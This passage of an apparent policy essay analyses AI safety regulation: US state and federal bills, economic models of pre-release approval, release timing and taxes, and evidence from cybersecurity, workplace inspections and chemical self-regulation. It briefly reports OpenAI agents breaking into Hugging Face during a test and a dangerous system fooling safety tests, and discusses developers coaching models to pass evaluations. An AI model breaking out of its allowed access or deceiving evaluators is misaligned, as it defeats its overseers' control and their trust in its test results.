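Obernolte and Trahan moved the safety provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for private verification of AI, says the bill's single standard is adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk. If so, the bill is an exception to ARI's claim that no proposal requires adequate safety. But Fathom wanted the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses early, so the standard may have limited force. Other proposals go further and would let a government block a release.

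The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting obligations on developers. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Trahan's office said the Act would federalise the California, New York and Illinois laws. At the time, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December.

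After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan began rewriting the bill. Under the outline she released on 19 November, the federal law would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). No speaker at the December panel predicted that a comprehensive law would pass within a year. The state laws therefore remain in place, and those in New York and Illinois are due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

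The two versions of the bill would affect safety spending very differently. Under Trahan's outline, a developer would face the federal or state requirement, whichever was higher. Under the original version, the federal requirement would also limit what states could demand in those three areas, even if it proved too low.

A developer can use much the same framework in California, New York and Illinois, so industry's argument for the original version, that 50 different laws would be expensive to follow, seems exaggerated for these three. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the laws are so alike that they have in effect created a national standard. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork, and Illinois's audit requirement is a real difference. The three laws place their main duties on companies with large revenues, so Schruers's claim that inconsistent rules hurt small businesses most applies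 less to them, though it may be true of AI laws in general.

### Weak rules as a first step

Dickens would like an international ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe. He still supports weak laws, mainly because they might help governments act later. Published test results and protected whistleblowers could reveal alarming behaviour in time for governments to react. A regulator that already knows who can build advanced AI would find stricter rules easier to enforce. He expects the weak laws to offer little direct protection, because he thinks a system dangerous enough to cause extinction could also fool the tests.

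Dickens is less sure that weak laws lead politically to strong ones. People who agree to a small request are sometimes more likely to agree to a larger one later, but a 1983 review by Beaman and colleagues, which he cites, found mixed evidence for this effect, and it concerned individuals rather than legislatures. A weak law might instead let politicians say they have already dealt with the problem. Campaigners also have limited time, and Dickens would rather they spend it on stronger rules.

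AI company executives have a different objection, that legislation interferes with better rules the companies would write for themselves. Dickens finds this hard to believe given their record. The objection would be more plausible against a law that forced every developer to use the same outdated test. SB 53 lets developers do more than it requires, although the incentive to promise less partly supports the executives' argument.

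SB 53 and the RAISE Act both replaced stronger proposals. SB 53 followed SB 1047, a much stricter bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. The stronger version of the RAISE Act had fines ten times as high and, at first, required outside evaluations. Dickens argues that supporting either law sacrificed nothing because neither was competing with a stronger bill. That overlooks the proposals they replaced, though supporters may have had no chance of passing those.

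The states' experience since then has been mixed. Illinois started from a similar law and added the audits that California and New York had dropped. New York, however, weakened its law to match California's weaker one, and Colorado replaced its law on algorithmic bias with a less demanding one. The Illinois audits may also have had less to do with SB 53's example than with Anthropic's Mythos model, whose hacking abilities had alarmed officials weeks before legislators approved the audits.

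Bullock wants Congress to start early, because a government can't build a capable regulator in a few months. But his concern about the federal draft is that a modest law which overrides the states could remain in place long after AI has outgrown it.

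## Government approval before release

Under the American state laws, a developer can release a dangerous model as long as it has published a safety framework and followed it. An approval rule would make the developer convince a regulator that the model meets a standard before releasing it. Such a rule comes closest to the fully regulation-mediated regime, because the developer spends whatever is needed to get approval.

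### What a firm spends to get approval

Suppose a regulator approves the invented firm's product only if the accident probability is 0.02% or lower, the social optimum in the worked example. The firm then spends $0.78bn on safety, none of it voluntary, as it would under a $0.78bn spending minimum.

A firm still spends more on safety than it must when it can't be sure of passing. Suppose the regulator can misjudge the firm's safety by the equivalent of up to $0.1bn of spending in either direction, with all errors equally likely. The firm can resubmit after a refusal, but each refusal costs it $1bn in lost sales. It then spends $0.88bn, enough to pass even if the regulator underestimates its safety by the full $0.1bn, and the accident probability falls to 0.012%.

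Cheap refusals have the opposite effect. If a refusal costs the firm only $10m and each test's error is independent of the last, the firm spends $0.73bn on safety and resubmits until it passes by chance, which takes about four attempts on average. The accident probability is then 0.026%, higher than the standard allows. A regulator can prevent this by counting earlier test results or charging a high fee for each resubmission.

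Spending also stays voluntary on anything the standard doesn't cover, such as dangers that nobody tests for or monitoring how people use the model after release.

Even a standard that produces the right amount of safety spending can let through products that aren't worth the risk. Suppose buyers would pay the invented firm $0.90bn for its product, and that the product has no other benefits. The firm's own costs, including its share of the remaining risk, are $0.80bn, so it releases the product. But the total cost to society is $0.98bn, which is $0.08bn more than the product is worth. To stop this release, the regulator would have to compare the product's benefits with its harm, as well as check the accident probability.

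### Approval in two stages

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, May 2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, models a regulator who makes that comparison. A developer has already designed an AI product and decides how many people can use it, first in the short run and then in the long run. Nobody yet knows how much the product will harm people other than its users. A limited release, called beta testing in the paper, may reveal this before the long-run decision.

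The chance that a test on μ people reveals anything is

π(μ) = (μ/κ)^α

up to κ people, the number that guarantees an answer. The exponent α is between 0 and 1, so the first testers teach the most. When a full release looks too risky, the best size for the test is

μ = κ · (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α))

or κ, if that is smaller. N is the population. Λ is the expected long-run gain per person from an informed decision, divided by the expected short-run loss from each tester, with each period weighted by its importance.

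Suppose that 100 million people would each pay $100 for the product in each of two equally important periods. If the product is harmful, each user causes $5,500 of harm to others in each period. The regulator thinks there is a 20% chance of this, so each early user brings $100 of benefit and $1,100 of expected harm. A test on 10 million people always reveals whether the product is harmful, and α is one half.

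Releasing the product to everyone at once would be a mistake, but so would banning it, because it is probably safe. The best test has 1.6 million users and a 40% chance of showing whether the product is safe. It costs society $1.6bn, and its expected later benefits are $3.2bn. If the test shows that the product is safe, everyone gets it. If the test shows harm or is inconclusive, the product stays off the market.

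A developer that bears none of the harm wouldn't run this test. It would sell to all 100 million people immediately and keep selling even after learning that the product was harmful. In the paper, a developer tests voluntarily only if its share of the expected harm exceeds the price it can charge.

Some developers limit releases voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, which they say was meant to gather information about risks before a wider release. A developer can therefore have its own reasons to go slowly, though the restricted release may still have been less cautious than a regulator would have wanted.

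### Why taxes fall short when beliefs are private

Economists often recommend taxing harm instead of controlling it directly. If the developer and the regulator agree about the risk, a tax equal to the realised harm works like full liability and leads the developer to make the right testing and release decisions.

The tax works less well when the developer and the regulator disagree about the risk. A developer that thinks the chance of harm is only 5% expects to pay $275 per user, so it tests on 10 million people instead of 1.6 million. One that thinks the chance is 1% expects to pay $55, less than the price it charges, so it releases to everyone. The tax is the right size, but these developers expect to pay little of it because they think harm is unlikely.

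The regulator could instead tax expected harm in advance, using its own estimate of $1,100 per user. The developer's optimism then matters less, because the tax is certain. But a developer that sees a 5% chance of harm still thinks the test is more likely to end in approval than the regulator does, so it tests on 2.3 million people. A tax of about $1,290 would reduce the test to 1.6 million people. To set that tax, the regulator has to know what the developer believes, and it can't find out by asking, because an optimistic developer can pretend to be worried and pay $1,100.

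The regulator has to set one tax for all developers. If half of them share its estimate of the chance of harm and half put the chance at 5%, the best single tax is about $1,200. The first group then tests on 1.3 million people and the second on 1.9 million.

This failure loses less than 1% of the value of testing. The loss grows as the two sides disagree more about what the test will find. If the regulator thought harm was 80% likely and each tester still cost society a net $1,000, the best single tax would lose about 30% of the value of testing.

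Approval avoids the problem. The regulator allows at most 1.6 million testers, then permits or forbids a full release based on the results. Every developer in the example uses its whole allowance because each wants a larger one. The regulator reaches the social optimum without knowing what any developer believes, and the result still holds when developers can't pay for all the harm they cause.

Taxes can work much like government approval. The best tax policy takes all of the developer's revenue when the evidence points to harm, which amounts to a ban. Guerreiro and colleagues also note that a tax that jumps sharply when a developer departs from the right test size would have the same effect as approval.

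More importantly, the analysis assumes that developers are never more worried than the regulator. If one were, an upper limit couldn't make it test more. The analysis also assumes that a bad product can be withdrawn, which isn't true of an AI model that anyone can download and keep. For such a model, the policy reduces to a single decision about whether to approve release, and the regulator in the example would refuse.

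Harm also rises in proportion to the number of users. This fits misinformation or fraud better than an AI agent that escapes. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a rule that applies only at release would have come too late to stop them.

### Why the 2023 version reached a different answer

In the first version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that neither approval nor compulsory testing was enough on its own. In that version, the developer also chooses how novel to make its product. A more novel product is more useful, but its harm is harder to predict.

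A regulator that approves any product worth more than the harm it does can leave a developer free to release the worse of two designs for society. In a hypothetical example, a familiar design is worth $10bn to its users and does $1bn of harm. A novel one is worth $12bn, and its harm is equally likely to be $2bn or $10bn. The regulator would approve both. The developer collects the full value from users, so it prefers the novel design. Society would be better off with the familiar design, which is worth $9bn after harm, compared with an average of $6bn for the novel one.

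Approval removes the worst products, but the developer still ignores the harm done by those that pass. Making the developer pay for that harm corrects its choice of design. The 2023 paper therefore recommends combining compulsory testing with liability, even if a court can take no more than the developer's revenue. If the test reveals the harm perfectly, the developer releases only products whose harm is below their revenue, so it can always pay. The policy wastes time testing products that are safe enough not to need it.

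The 2026 version removes the developer's choice of novelty and adds disagreement about risk. Approval now works largely because the developer can choose only the number of users. Liability, which made the earlier policy work, now fails because developers may not take it seriously enough.

Real developers choose their designs and may also be too optimistic, but neither version solves both problems or lets the developer spend money on making a given design safer. Both versions support using approval to decide who should get a product and when, but they can't show whether it leads to the right amount of safety spending.

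### Minimum standards and compulsory delays

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, studies two developers competing to release first. More development time makes each system better and safer, but the first to release takes most of the market. The March 2026 preprint is marked preliminary and incomplete, and it has not been peer-reviewed.

In the paper's main numerical example, quality after t units of time is 1 − e^(−t), and the harm from a release is the square of the shortfall from perfect quality. The first developer to release gets 70% of the market. A developer with no rival would release at time 2.40, slightly before the social optimum of 2.64. If it has a rival, the first release comes at time 0.38, when quality is 32%.

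A tax equal to the harm would move this first release only to 0.78, because it leaves the advantage of being first in place. A minimum quality of 93% removes that advantage. Neither developer can release before 2.64, and by then each would lose more than it gained by waiting longer, so both release on the same day and the standard achieves the social optimum.

Qi's formulas don't support the paper's claims that both developers would release at 0.38 without a rule and that any standard between 32% and 93% would be an improvement. If one developer releases at 0.38, the other earns more by waiting until 2.40 than by sharing the market for a poor product. The table takes this into account. Welfare is the value to users minus the harm, in the paper's units.

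| Minimum quality | Release times | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 and 2.40 | 0.06 |
| 48% | 0.65 for both | −0.06 |
| 80% | 1.61 for both | 0.61 |
| 93% | 2.64 for both | 0.71 |
| 99% | 4.61 for both | 0.62 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 for both | 0.50 |

A weak standard can make things worse. With a standard of 48%, the early product is good enough that the second developer no longer wants to wait, so the public gets two mediocre systems instead of a bad one and a good one. Laufer and colleagues found that regulation can also backfire in supply chains, but for a different reason.

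Suppose a developer must announce that its model is finished, then wait before releasing it, and can't change it during the wait, just as a company can't reformulate a drug under review. Qi argues that developers would announce earlier to protect their place in the queue. With a wait of 0.19, they would freeze their models at 17% quality and still release them at time 0.38.

The proof doesn't establish this, because the delay pushes back every developer's sales by the same amount and so doesn't change whether leading pays better than following. Under the proof's equations, the first developer still announces at 0.38, with 32% quality, and releases at 0.57, so the public gets the same model later.

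A delay could still lower quality if the benefits of being first come with the announcement, perhaps because it attracts customers and investors. Qi lists this timing among the conditions for the result, but expects a delay to raise quality if developers can keep improving their models while they wait. A regulator that imposes a waiting period should therefore let developers fix faults found during it, then check that the fixes haven't caused new ones.

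Qi notes that a standard may also act as a delay if nobody can define it precisely, and that European bodies have repeatedly been late with the technical standards for the AI Act.

### Proposals and current practice

In June 2026, Anthropic published a framework asking Congress for binding rules. According to Quartz, it would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, if their developer earns more than $500m from AI or spends more than $1bn on AI research and development. The developer would have to test for biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development. At least one qualified outsider would review the findings, and fines would depend on worldwide revenue.

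The government could also block or delay a release that posed a catastrophic risk. This is weaker than requiring approval before every release, because a developer may ignore the standard and hope that officials don't act. Meeting the 0.02% standard raises the invented firm's own costs by $0.28bn. If a blocked release would cost it $1bn, the firm meets the standard only if it thinks the chance of being blocked otherwise is above 28%.

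ARI's August blueprint would have the government set the safety standard. A bill from Senator Mark Warner would make developers give the government access to their models but would not require its approval.

| Measure | Check before release | Power to stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump's executive order | Government access if the developer agrees | None |
| Senator Warner's bill | Compulsory government access | None |
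| Anthropic's framework | Compulsory tests with outside review | Government may block or delay |
| China's filing system | Compulsory security assessment | No release without approval |

Access without approval resembles the first stage of the two-stage policy without the second. In the earlier example, a developer that bore none of the harm would keep selling after a test showed its product was dangerous. Access could still change what the developer spends on safety if officials might warn the public or Congress might react to their findings. It would also give the government practice at testing models, which any later approval system would need.

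The executive order asks for voluntary access and stops short of mandatory review, Quartz reports. The administration seems to go further in practice, as in the June interventions over models from Anthropic and OpenAI that ARI describes. Such informal pressure can stop a release, but the developer has little idea of how much safety spending would be enough. It might spend more to be sure, or put the effort into staying on good terms with officials.

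Since August 2023, China has required generative AI services to file their algorithms and pass a security assessment before release. Qi calls this system the only working one of compulsory approval for AI models and reports that the authorities had approved thousands of filings by October 2025. The paper has no data on whether the requirement made Chinese models safer or worse.

### When the regulator is wrong

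Guerreiro and colleagues judge every policy by the regulator's beliefs, so approval reaches the social optimum partly by definition. If the developer is right about the risk, approval can do a lot of damage.

If the developer that sees a 5% chance of harm is right, the best test has 10 million users and is worth $7.8bn to society. The regulator allows only 1.6 million users, which reduces the test's value to $3.5bn, mainly because a test of that size usually reveals nothing and the product stays off the market. Approval therefore costs society about $4.2bn. If the regulator is right and the country relies on liability instead, the same developer tests on 10 million people and society loses about $3.6bn compared with the best policy. The two losses are similar, so the choice between approval and liability depends on whose judgement deserves more trust.

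Developers know their own systems better than regulators do, but they also profit from believing them safe. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well when developers know much more than the regulator, the two largely agree about the risk, and courts can enforce payment. They favour approval when disagreement is large or harm is hard to trace. Catastrophic risks seem to fit the case for approval better, while a chatbot that gives bad travel advice seems to fit the case for liability.

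Competition may make it harder for the regulator to catch up with what firms know. An earlier version of the same paper (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) describes a study by Callander and Li in which firms know more than the regulator about a technology's effects. As competition increases, the regulator is less able to get reliable information from firms and less likely to approve useful innovations.

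Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, see a related difficulty. Governments struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones quickly. If they rely on industry to do it for them, private companies end up making decisions about values that belong to the public. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.)

In Qi's example, a regulator unsure where to set the quality standard usually does less damage by setting it too high than too low. Demanding 99.9% quality more than doubles the waiting time but still leaves society far better off than demanding 48%. However, the example assumes that the product never becomes obsolete and that nobody releases it abroad in the meantime. A very high standard protects fewer people if developers can move their releases to a country without one.

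### Standards written for incumbents

An established developer may want approval rules that suit it. Suppose the second firm from the worked example, which would lose $400bn in an accident and already spends $0.6bn on safety, advises the regulator. It could recommend a maximum accident probability of 0.05%, which it already meets. The rule would add $0.13bn to its less careful rival's costs and nothing to its own. It would improve safety but still allow a higher accident probability than the socially optimal 0.02%.

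Anthropic's framework is open to the same suspicion, since the company would have to meet the rules it proposes and may already do much of what they require. But the framework's thresholds would spare small companies, so it would do little to keep newcomers out. The thresholds would also cover many more companies than a couple of large ones. Qi cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of more than 30 models above 10²⁵ operations, from 12 developers, by mid-2025, although some of those developers may fall below the financial thresholds.

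Government officials might also misuse an approval system. Quartz reports that the US government put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The ability to refuse a release would give officials a powerful way to punish a developer for something unrelated to safety. Published standards, written reasons and a right of appeal would make this harder, but a year-long appeal would be little help if the model will be out of date in six months.

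### Passing the test without being safe

In both economic models, the regulator learns something true about the product. A real regulator sees test results, which a developer can improve without making its AI model much safer. The developer might train the model on questions like those in the test, or correct the failures the test finds without fixing their underlying cause.

Suppose the invented firm can raise its score this way, and a dollar of coaching raises it as much as two dollars of genuine safety work. To earn the score for a 0.02% accident probability, the firm spends $0.46bn on safety and $0.16bn on coaching. The true accident probability is 0.1%, which is still lower than the unregulated 0.2% because genuine safety work also raises the score.

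If coaching is ten times as effective as safety work, the firm needs to spend only $0.04bn on coaching. Its safety spending rises only from $0.32bn to $0.34bn, and the accident probability is 0.18%, nine times what the regulator believes it has approved. The firm's total spending is about half of what honest compliance would cost, which is one sign a regulator could look for.

Keeping the tests secret and changing them often makes coaching less effective. Holding the developer liable after approval also helps, because coaching does nothing to prevent an accident the developer would have to pay for. This is another argument for the combination in the 2023 paper, and against letting approval protect a developer from lawsuits.

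## Evidence from cybersecurity, workplace inspection and the chemical industry

No study seems to have measured how an AI law changed what a developer spends on safety. The closest work describes how staff win budgets inside companies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of earlier studies, reports that employees who work on responsible AI often cite current and expected laws, including the EU AI Act, when they ask for investment. Citing laws works best in companies with established legal and compliance departments.

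This may be crowding in, because a law requires nothing before it takes effect. But a company might also be preparing to meet only the legal minimum, and the review has no spending figures that would distinguish the two explanations.

Older industries have had disclosure laws, inspections and voluntary codes for decades. Researchers have measured how identity theft, injuries and pollution changed in those industries, but rarely how much companies spent.

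### A ceiling on security spending

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, ask how much a company should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. The company chooses its spending z to maximise

[v − S(z, v)] · L − z

In this unregulated regime, L is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that someone attacks. An attack succeeds with probability v without extra security, and with probability S(z, v) after the company has spent z on it.

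Suppose any attack on a company will succeed if the company spends nothing on security, giving it an expected loss of $400,000. Spending $100,000 halves the risk, which reduces the expected loss to $200,000. Spending another $100,000 cuts the risk to a third of its original level, which reduces the expected loss to about $133,000. The company should spend only the first $100,000, or 25% of its original expected loss, because the second $100,000 would save it about $67,000.

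Gordon and Loeb prove that for two broad families of curves, the best level of spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss the company would expect if it spent nothing. The invented firm in the worked example stays within this limit, since it spent $0.32bn against an expected loss of $1bn.

The limit does not always hold. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed curves that satisfy all of the original assumptions and justify spending almost 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition raised that share to close to 100%. Suppose the expected loss is $1m, and $1m of security would remove the threat completely. If the remaining risk is proportional to the square of the spending still needed to reach $1m, the best level of spending is $500,000.

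*Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) cites two later proofs that the 37% rule is general, but Willemson's counterexample is still valid under the 2002 assumptions. The rule does hold whenever the percentage of remaining risk that each extra dollar removes stays constant or falls. Nobody knows whether AI safety work follows that pattern.

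Even where the rule holds, 37% is an upper limit, not a recommended budget for AI safety, and the best level may be far lower. Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses, because a company facing one would probably pay extra to avoid the risk. Tsoy uses the form of one of their curves to model AI accidents and also leaves out catastrophes.

Another of their results may be more useful for AI. On the second family of curves, very vulnerable information is so expensive to protect that a company does best not to protect it. In one of their examples, security spending is worthwhile only if an attack's chance of success before any spending is between about 10% and 70%. A profit-seeking developer might likewise neglect its most dangerous weakness because small improvements there achieve little.

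### Adding harm to other people

The 2015 report by Gordon and colleagues for the US Department of Homeland Security includes a version of the model that counts losses to outsiders, which makes the ceiling 37% of the expected loss to everyone. For the invented firm, the ceiling rises from $0.37bn to $3.7bn, but the best level of spending rises only from $0.32bn to $0.78bn. The ceiling is therefore a poor guide to the size of the gap between the private and social optimum.

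The executives interviewed gave little or no thought to harm to others when they set security budgets, which took between 3% and 12% of IT spending. A few interviews can't establish how common this is, but theory predicts it. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) likewise warned that companies may rationally spend less on security than society would want.

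Gordon and colleagues also studied four companies that had suffered major breaches: Target, Neiman Marcus, RSA and JPMorgan Chase. Companies raised their security spending immediately and substantially after such breaches. Breaches often hurt a company's earnings that year but usually had little long-term effect on its shares. OpenAI and Anthropic also increased their safety efforts after the incidents of summer 2026. With only four cases, all chosen because of a major breach, we can't tell how long the extra effort lasts.

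### Requiring only what an inspector can see

A second paper in the 2015 report examines when a mandate improves security. The government can check some of what a company does, such as how quickly it installs software updates, but it can't easily check the quality of the company's software. In the partly regulated regime, the law therefore sets a minimum for the work that is easy to check and lets the company decide how much of the other work to do.

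In an invented example, a company expects to lose $8m if it spends nothing on security. Spending $1m on either of two kinds of security halves the risk, and spending $2m cuts it to a third. Without a rule, the company spends $1m on each kind. A law then requires it to spend $2m on the kind that inspectors can check.

| What the company does | Checkable security ($m) | Other security ($m) | Total ($m) | Share of the original risk left |
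|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1 | 1 | 2 | 25% |
| Keeps its total budget fixed | 2 | 0 | 2 | 33% |
| Chooses the budget that minimises its own costs | 2 | 0.63 | 2.63 | 20% |
| Leaves its other work unchanged | 2 | 1 | 3 | 17% |

If the budget is fixed, the rule makes the company less secure, because the company had already divided the money in the best way. If the company can adjust its budget, the extra $1m of required work displaces only $0.37m of other work, and security improves.

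Gordon and colleagues prove more general versions of these results. A rule can improve security at no extra cost if the company had been dividing a fixed budget badly and the government knows which kind of work the company was neglecting. If the two kinds of work support each other, the company spends at least as much on the voluntary work as before. If they are close substitutes, the cut in voluntary work can outweigh the gain from the required work.

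The fixed-budget case may apply to AI because developers can raise money quickly, but experienced safety researchers are probably harder to find. A law that requires a lot of documentation may leave these researchers less time to find faults, at least for the first year or two.

These are theorems, and Gordon and colleagues did not test them against data. They considered the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires American public companies to have reliable controls over financial reporting and so, in practice, secure computers. They suspect that the Act raised security spending, but 13 years later nobody had verified this because companies don't report that spending separately. AI companies don't report safety spending separately either.

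*Empirical Evidence on the Determinants of Cybersecurity Investments in Private Sector Firms*, a survey, concluded that treating cybersecurity as part of financial controls encourages companies to invest in it. But companies that care more about security may both classify it that way and spend more on it, which could also explain the result.

### Breach-disclosure laws

By the end of 2009, 45 American states had laws requiring companies to tell people when their personal data had been lost or stolen. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimates the laws' effect by using the fact that states adopted them at different times. The data are victims' complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, grouped into 800 half-yearly observations by state. The analysis controls for lasting differences between states and for changes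 that affected the whole country in a given year.

The Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016) found that these laws reduced identity theft by an average of 6.1%. A pre-publication version estimated 5.7%. In 2008, the same researchers had found no statistically significant effect, according to iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?* The effect is believable, but the evidence for it isn't strong, because the effect is small and appears only in later versions.

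The overall fall in identity theft also doesn't show that companies spent more on security. Romanosky and colleagues describe two ways the laws could reduce identity theft. Companies might improve their security to avoid the cost and embarrassment of a notice, or customers who received a notice might protect themselves by closing accounts and freezing their credit. The second could happen without companies spending any more on security. Romanosky and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that companies did invest after the laws passed, but give no amounts.

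Researchers can't measure a disclosure law's effect simply by counting reported breaches, because the law makes companies report breaches they would previously have kept quiet. Reported breaches rose after the laws took effect, whether or not actual breaches did. AI incident reports will probably rise for the same reason under the new state laws, so a rise would be poor evidence that AI had become more dangerous.

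State breach laws also differ in who must receive a notice, who can sue and how much risk of harm triggers the duty to notify. A newer study, described in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*, criticises earlier legal scholarship for ignoring these differences. An average effect of 6% could come from a mix of laws that work well and laws that do nothing.

### Whether customers leave

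A disclosure law can raise voluntary spending only if someone punishes the company for what it discloses. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, tested whether customers do. In September 2014, the American retailer Home Depot acknowledged a theft of, by its own estimate, 56 million card numbers. Using debit card sales at 302 Home Depot stores for 20 weeks around the announcement, they compared the 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, its main rival, with the 114 that were farther away, on the theory that customers near a Lowe's could switch more easily.

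They found no sign that the stores near a rival lost business, and concluded that disclosure laws may be ineffective. Their evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. The estimated effect on sales is close to zero but so imprecise that sales could have fallen by 15%. The estimate for customer visits is more precise, and makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The design would also miss any loss that was equally large in both groups of stores.

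Hydari and colleagues cite a study of another retailer in which affected customers did spend less, though the effect faded. Romanosky and colleagues cite a study in which share prices fell by 0.6% on the day a company disclosed a privacy breach, but the drop was brief.

In the worked example, a disclosure law raised safety spending by $0.14bn only because it doubled what the firm would lose from an accident. If the customers lost because of disclosure added just 5% to the firm's loss, spending would rise by $0.01bn. Customers have even less to react to when AI incident reports are confidential, as they are in California and New York.

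An AI disaster that killed people would presumably drive away more customers than stolen card numbers did. The retail evidence is a better guide to minor AI incidents, after which a developer may be right to expect most customers to stay.

### Random inspections of workplaces

The best-designed study of enforcement comes from workplace safety. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) uses a Californian programme that randomly selected workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. It compares 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected.

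Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales or the companies' chances of survival. Because inspections were assigned at random, these results are much stronger evidence than a comparison between companies that regulators had picked for their bad records.

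A later study by the same three researchers, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), examined random inspections by the federal safety agency. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9%. The agency could have prevented more than twice as many by choosing workplaces where inspections would prevent the most injuries.

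Inspected and uninspected workplaces were subject to the same safety rules, so these studies measure the effect of checking compliance with existing rules. This resembles the partly regulated regime with a minimum that some firms were failing to meet. The studies measured injuries rather than safety spending. But injuries would not have fallen if employers had merely replaced their own safety work with equally effective required work, so crowding out was at most partial.

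This evidence supports AI audits like those due to start in Illinois in 2028, but AI models are harder to inspect than workplaces. A workplace inspector knows that a saw needs a guard and can see whether it has one. Nobody has an equally good checklist for an AI model, so an auditor may find missing documents but overlook a serious fault.

### A voluntary programme in the chemical industry

In 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1985, the Canadian chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a programme in which members promised to follow codes on safety and the environment. Its American counterpart adopted the programme in 1988. In its early years, the American programme had no serious penalties for members that broke the codes. In that respect it resembles the safety frameworks that AI developers wrote for themselves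 before any law enforced them, although chemical companies did have to obey ordinary pollution laws.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, using emissions that plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. Members reduced their pollution no faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested they reduced it more slowly. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. Without penalties, a company can benefit from such a programme's reputation while doing little to meet its aims.

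Companies chose whether to join, so the comparison may partly reflect what kind of company joined. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this and weighted chemicals by toxicity. They reached a harsher conclusion, estimating that membership raised a plant's pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

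The same two researchers found almost the opposite for accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by more than two-thirds. The effect is surprisingly large, but the contrast with pollution makes economic sense because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and may kill its staff, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbours.

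If AI developers behave the same way, voluntary agreements such as the White House accord of September 2026 should do most to reduce failures that embarrass or damage the developers, and least to reduce harm to outsiders, where the gap between private and socially optimal safety spending is widest.

### Cutting pollution to head off a law

Companies sometimes spend voluntarily because they fear a stricter rule. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett model an industry that chooses how much to clean up before the public decides whether to campaign for a law. Because campaigning is expensive, the industry can prevent it by cleaning up just enough that a campaign isn't worthwhile.

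In the worked example, suppose a campaign would cost the public $0.5bn and would certainly produce a law requiring the socially optimal $0.78bn of safety spending. If the firm spends its usual $0.32bn, the law would spare the public $1.62bn of expected harm, so they would campaign. If the firm raises its spending to $0.52bn, the law would spare them only $0.5bn, so they would not. The firm's own costs would then be $0.59bn, compared with $0.80bn under the law.

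Society is also better off when the firm pre-empts the law, at a total cost of $1.27bn, than when the public pays for a campaign and gets the law, at $1.48bn. Maxwell and colleagues reach the same favourable view of pre-emption in their model. This advantage depends on campaigns being expensive, because the total cost would be only $0.98bn if the public could get the law without paying for a campaign.

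One test of the theory compared toxic emissions across American states in the late 1980s and early 1990s, using membership in conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation. Emissions fell faster in states where more people belonged to these groups. The test measured pollution, and the result is a correlation. Companies in those states may also have had customers and employees who cared more about the environment.

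A weak law can also crowd out voluntary spending through this mechanism. Suppose a law requires $0.40bn and the public then loses interest. The firm no longer fears a campaign, so it cuts its spending from $0.52bn to $0.40bn, and the accident probability rises from 0.08% to 0.14%. A federal law that blocked stricter state laws could have a similar effect on AI developers, unless they still feared action by Congress.

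### Direct evidence of crowding out

No study seems to have tracked a company's voluntary safety budget before and after a mandate. Laboratory experiments come closer to isolating the effect, though they use students and small sums. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Falk and Kosfeld gave one player 120 points, any number of which the player could pass to a second player, who received double. The second player could either require a minimum transfer or leave the amount up to the first player.

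When a minimum of 5 points could be imposed, players left free to choose passed on about 25 on average, while those subject to the minimum passed on about 12. Many resented the distrust it implied. When the minimum was 20, the averages were almost equal, because the higher minimum forced the least generous players to give more. As in several of the economic models, a low minimum was the most harmful.

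Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the experiment and found that this reaction was usually too small to outweigh the benefit of a minimum. An AI company is also less likely than a student to resent a rule that applies to all its competitors. The effect may still matter for individual researchers if a law reduces work they believed in to paperwork.

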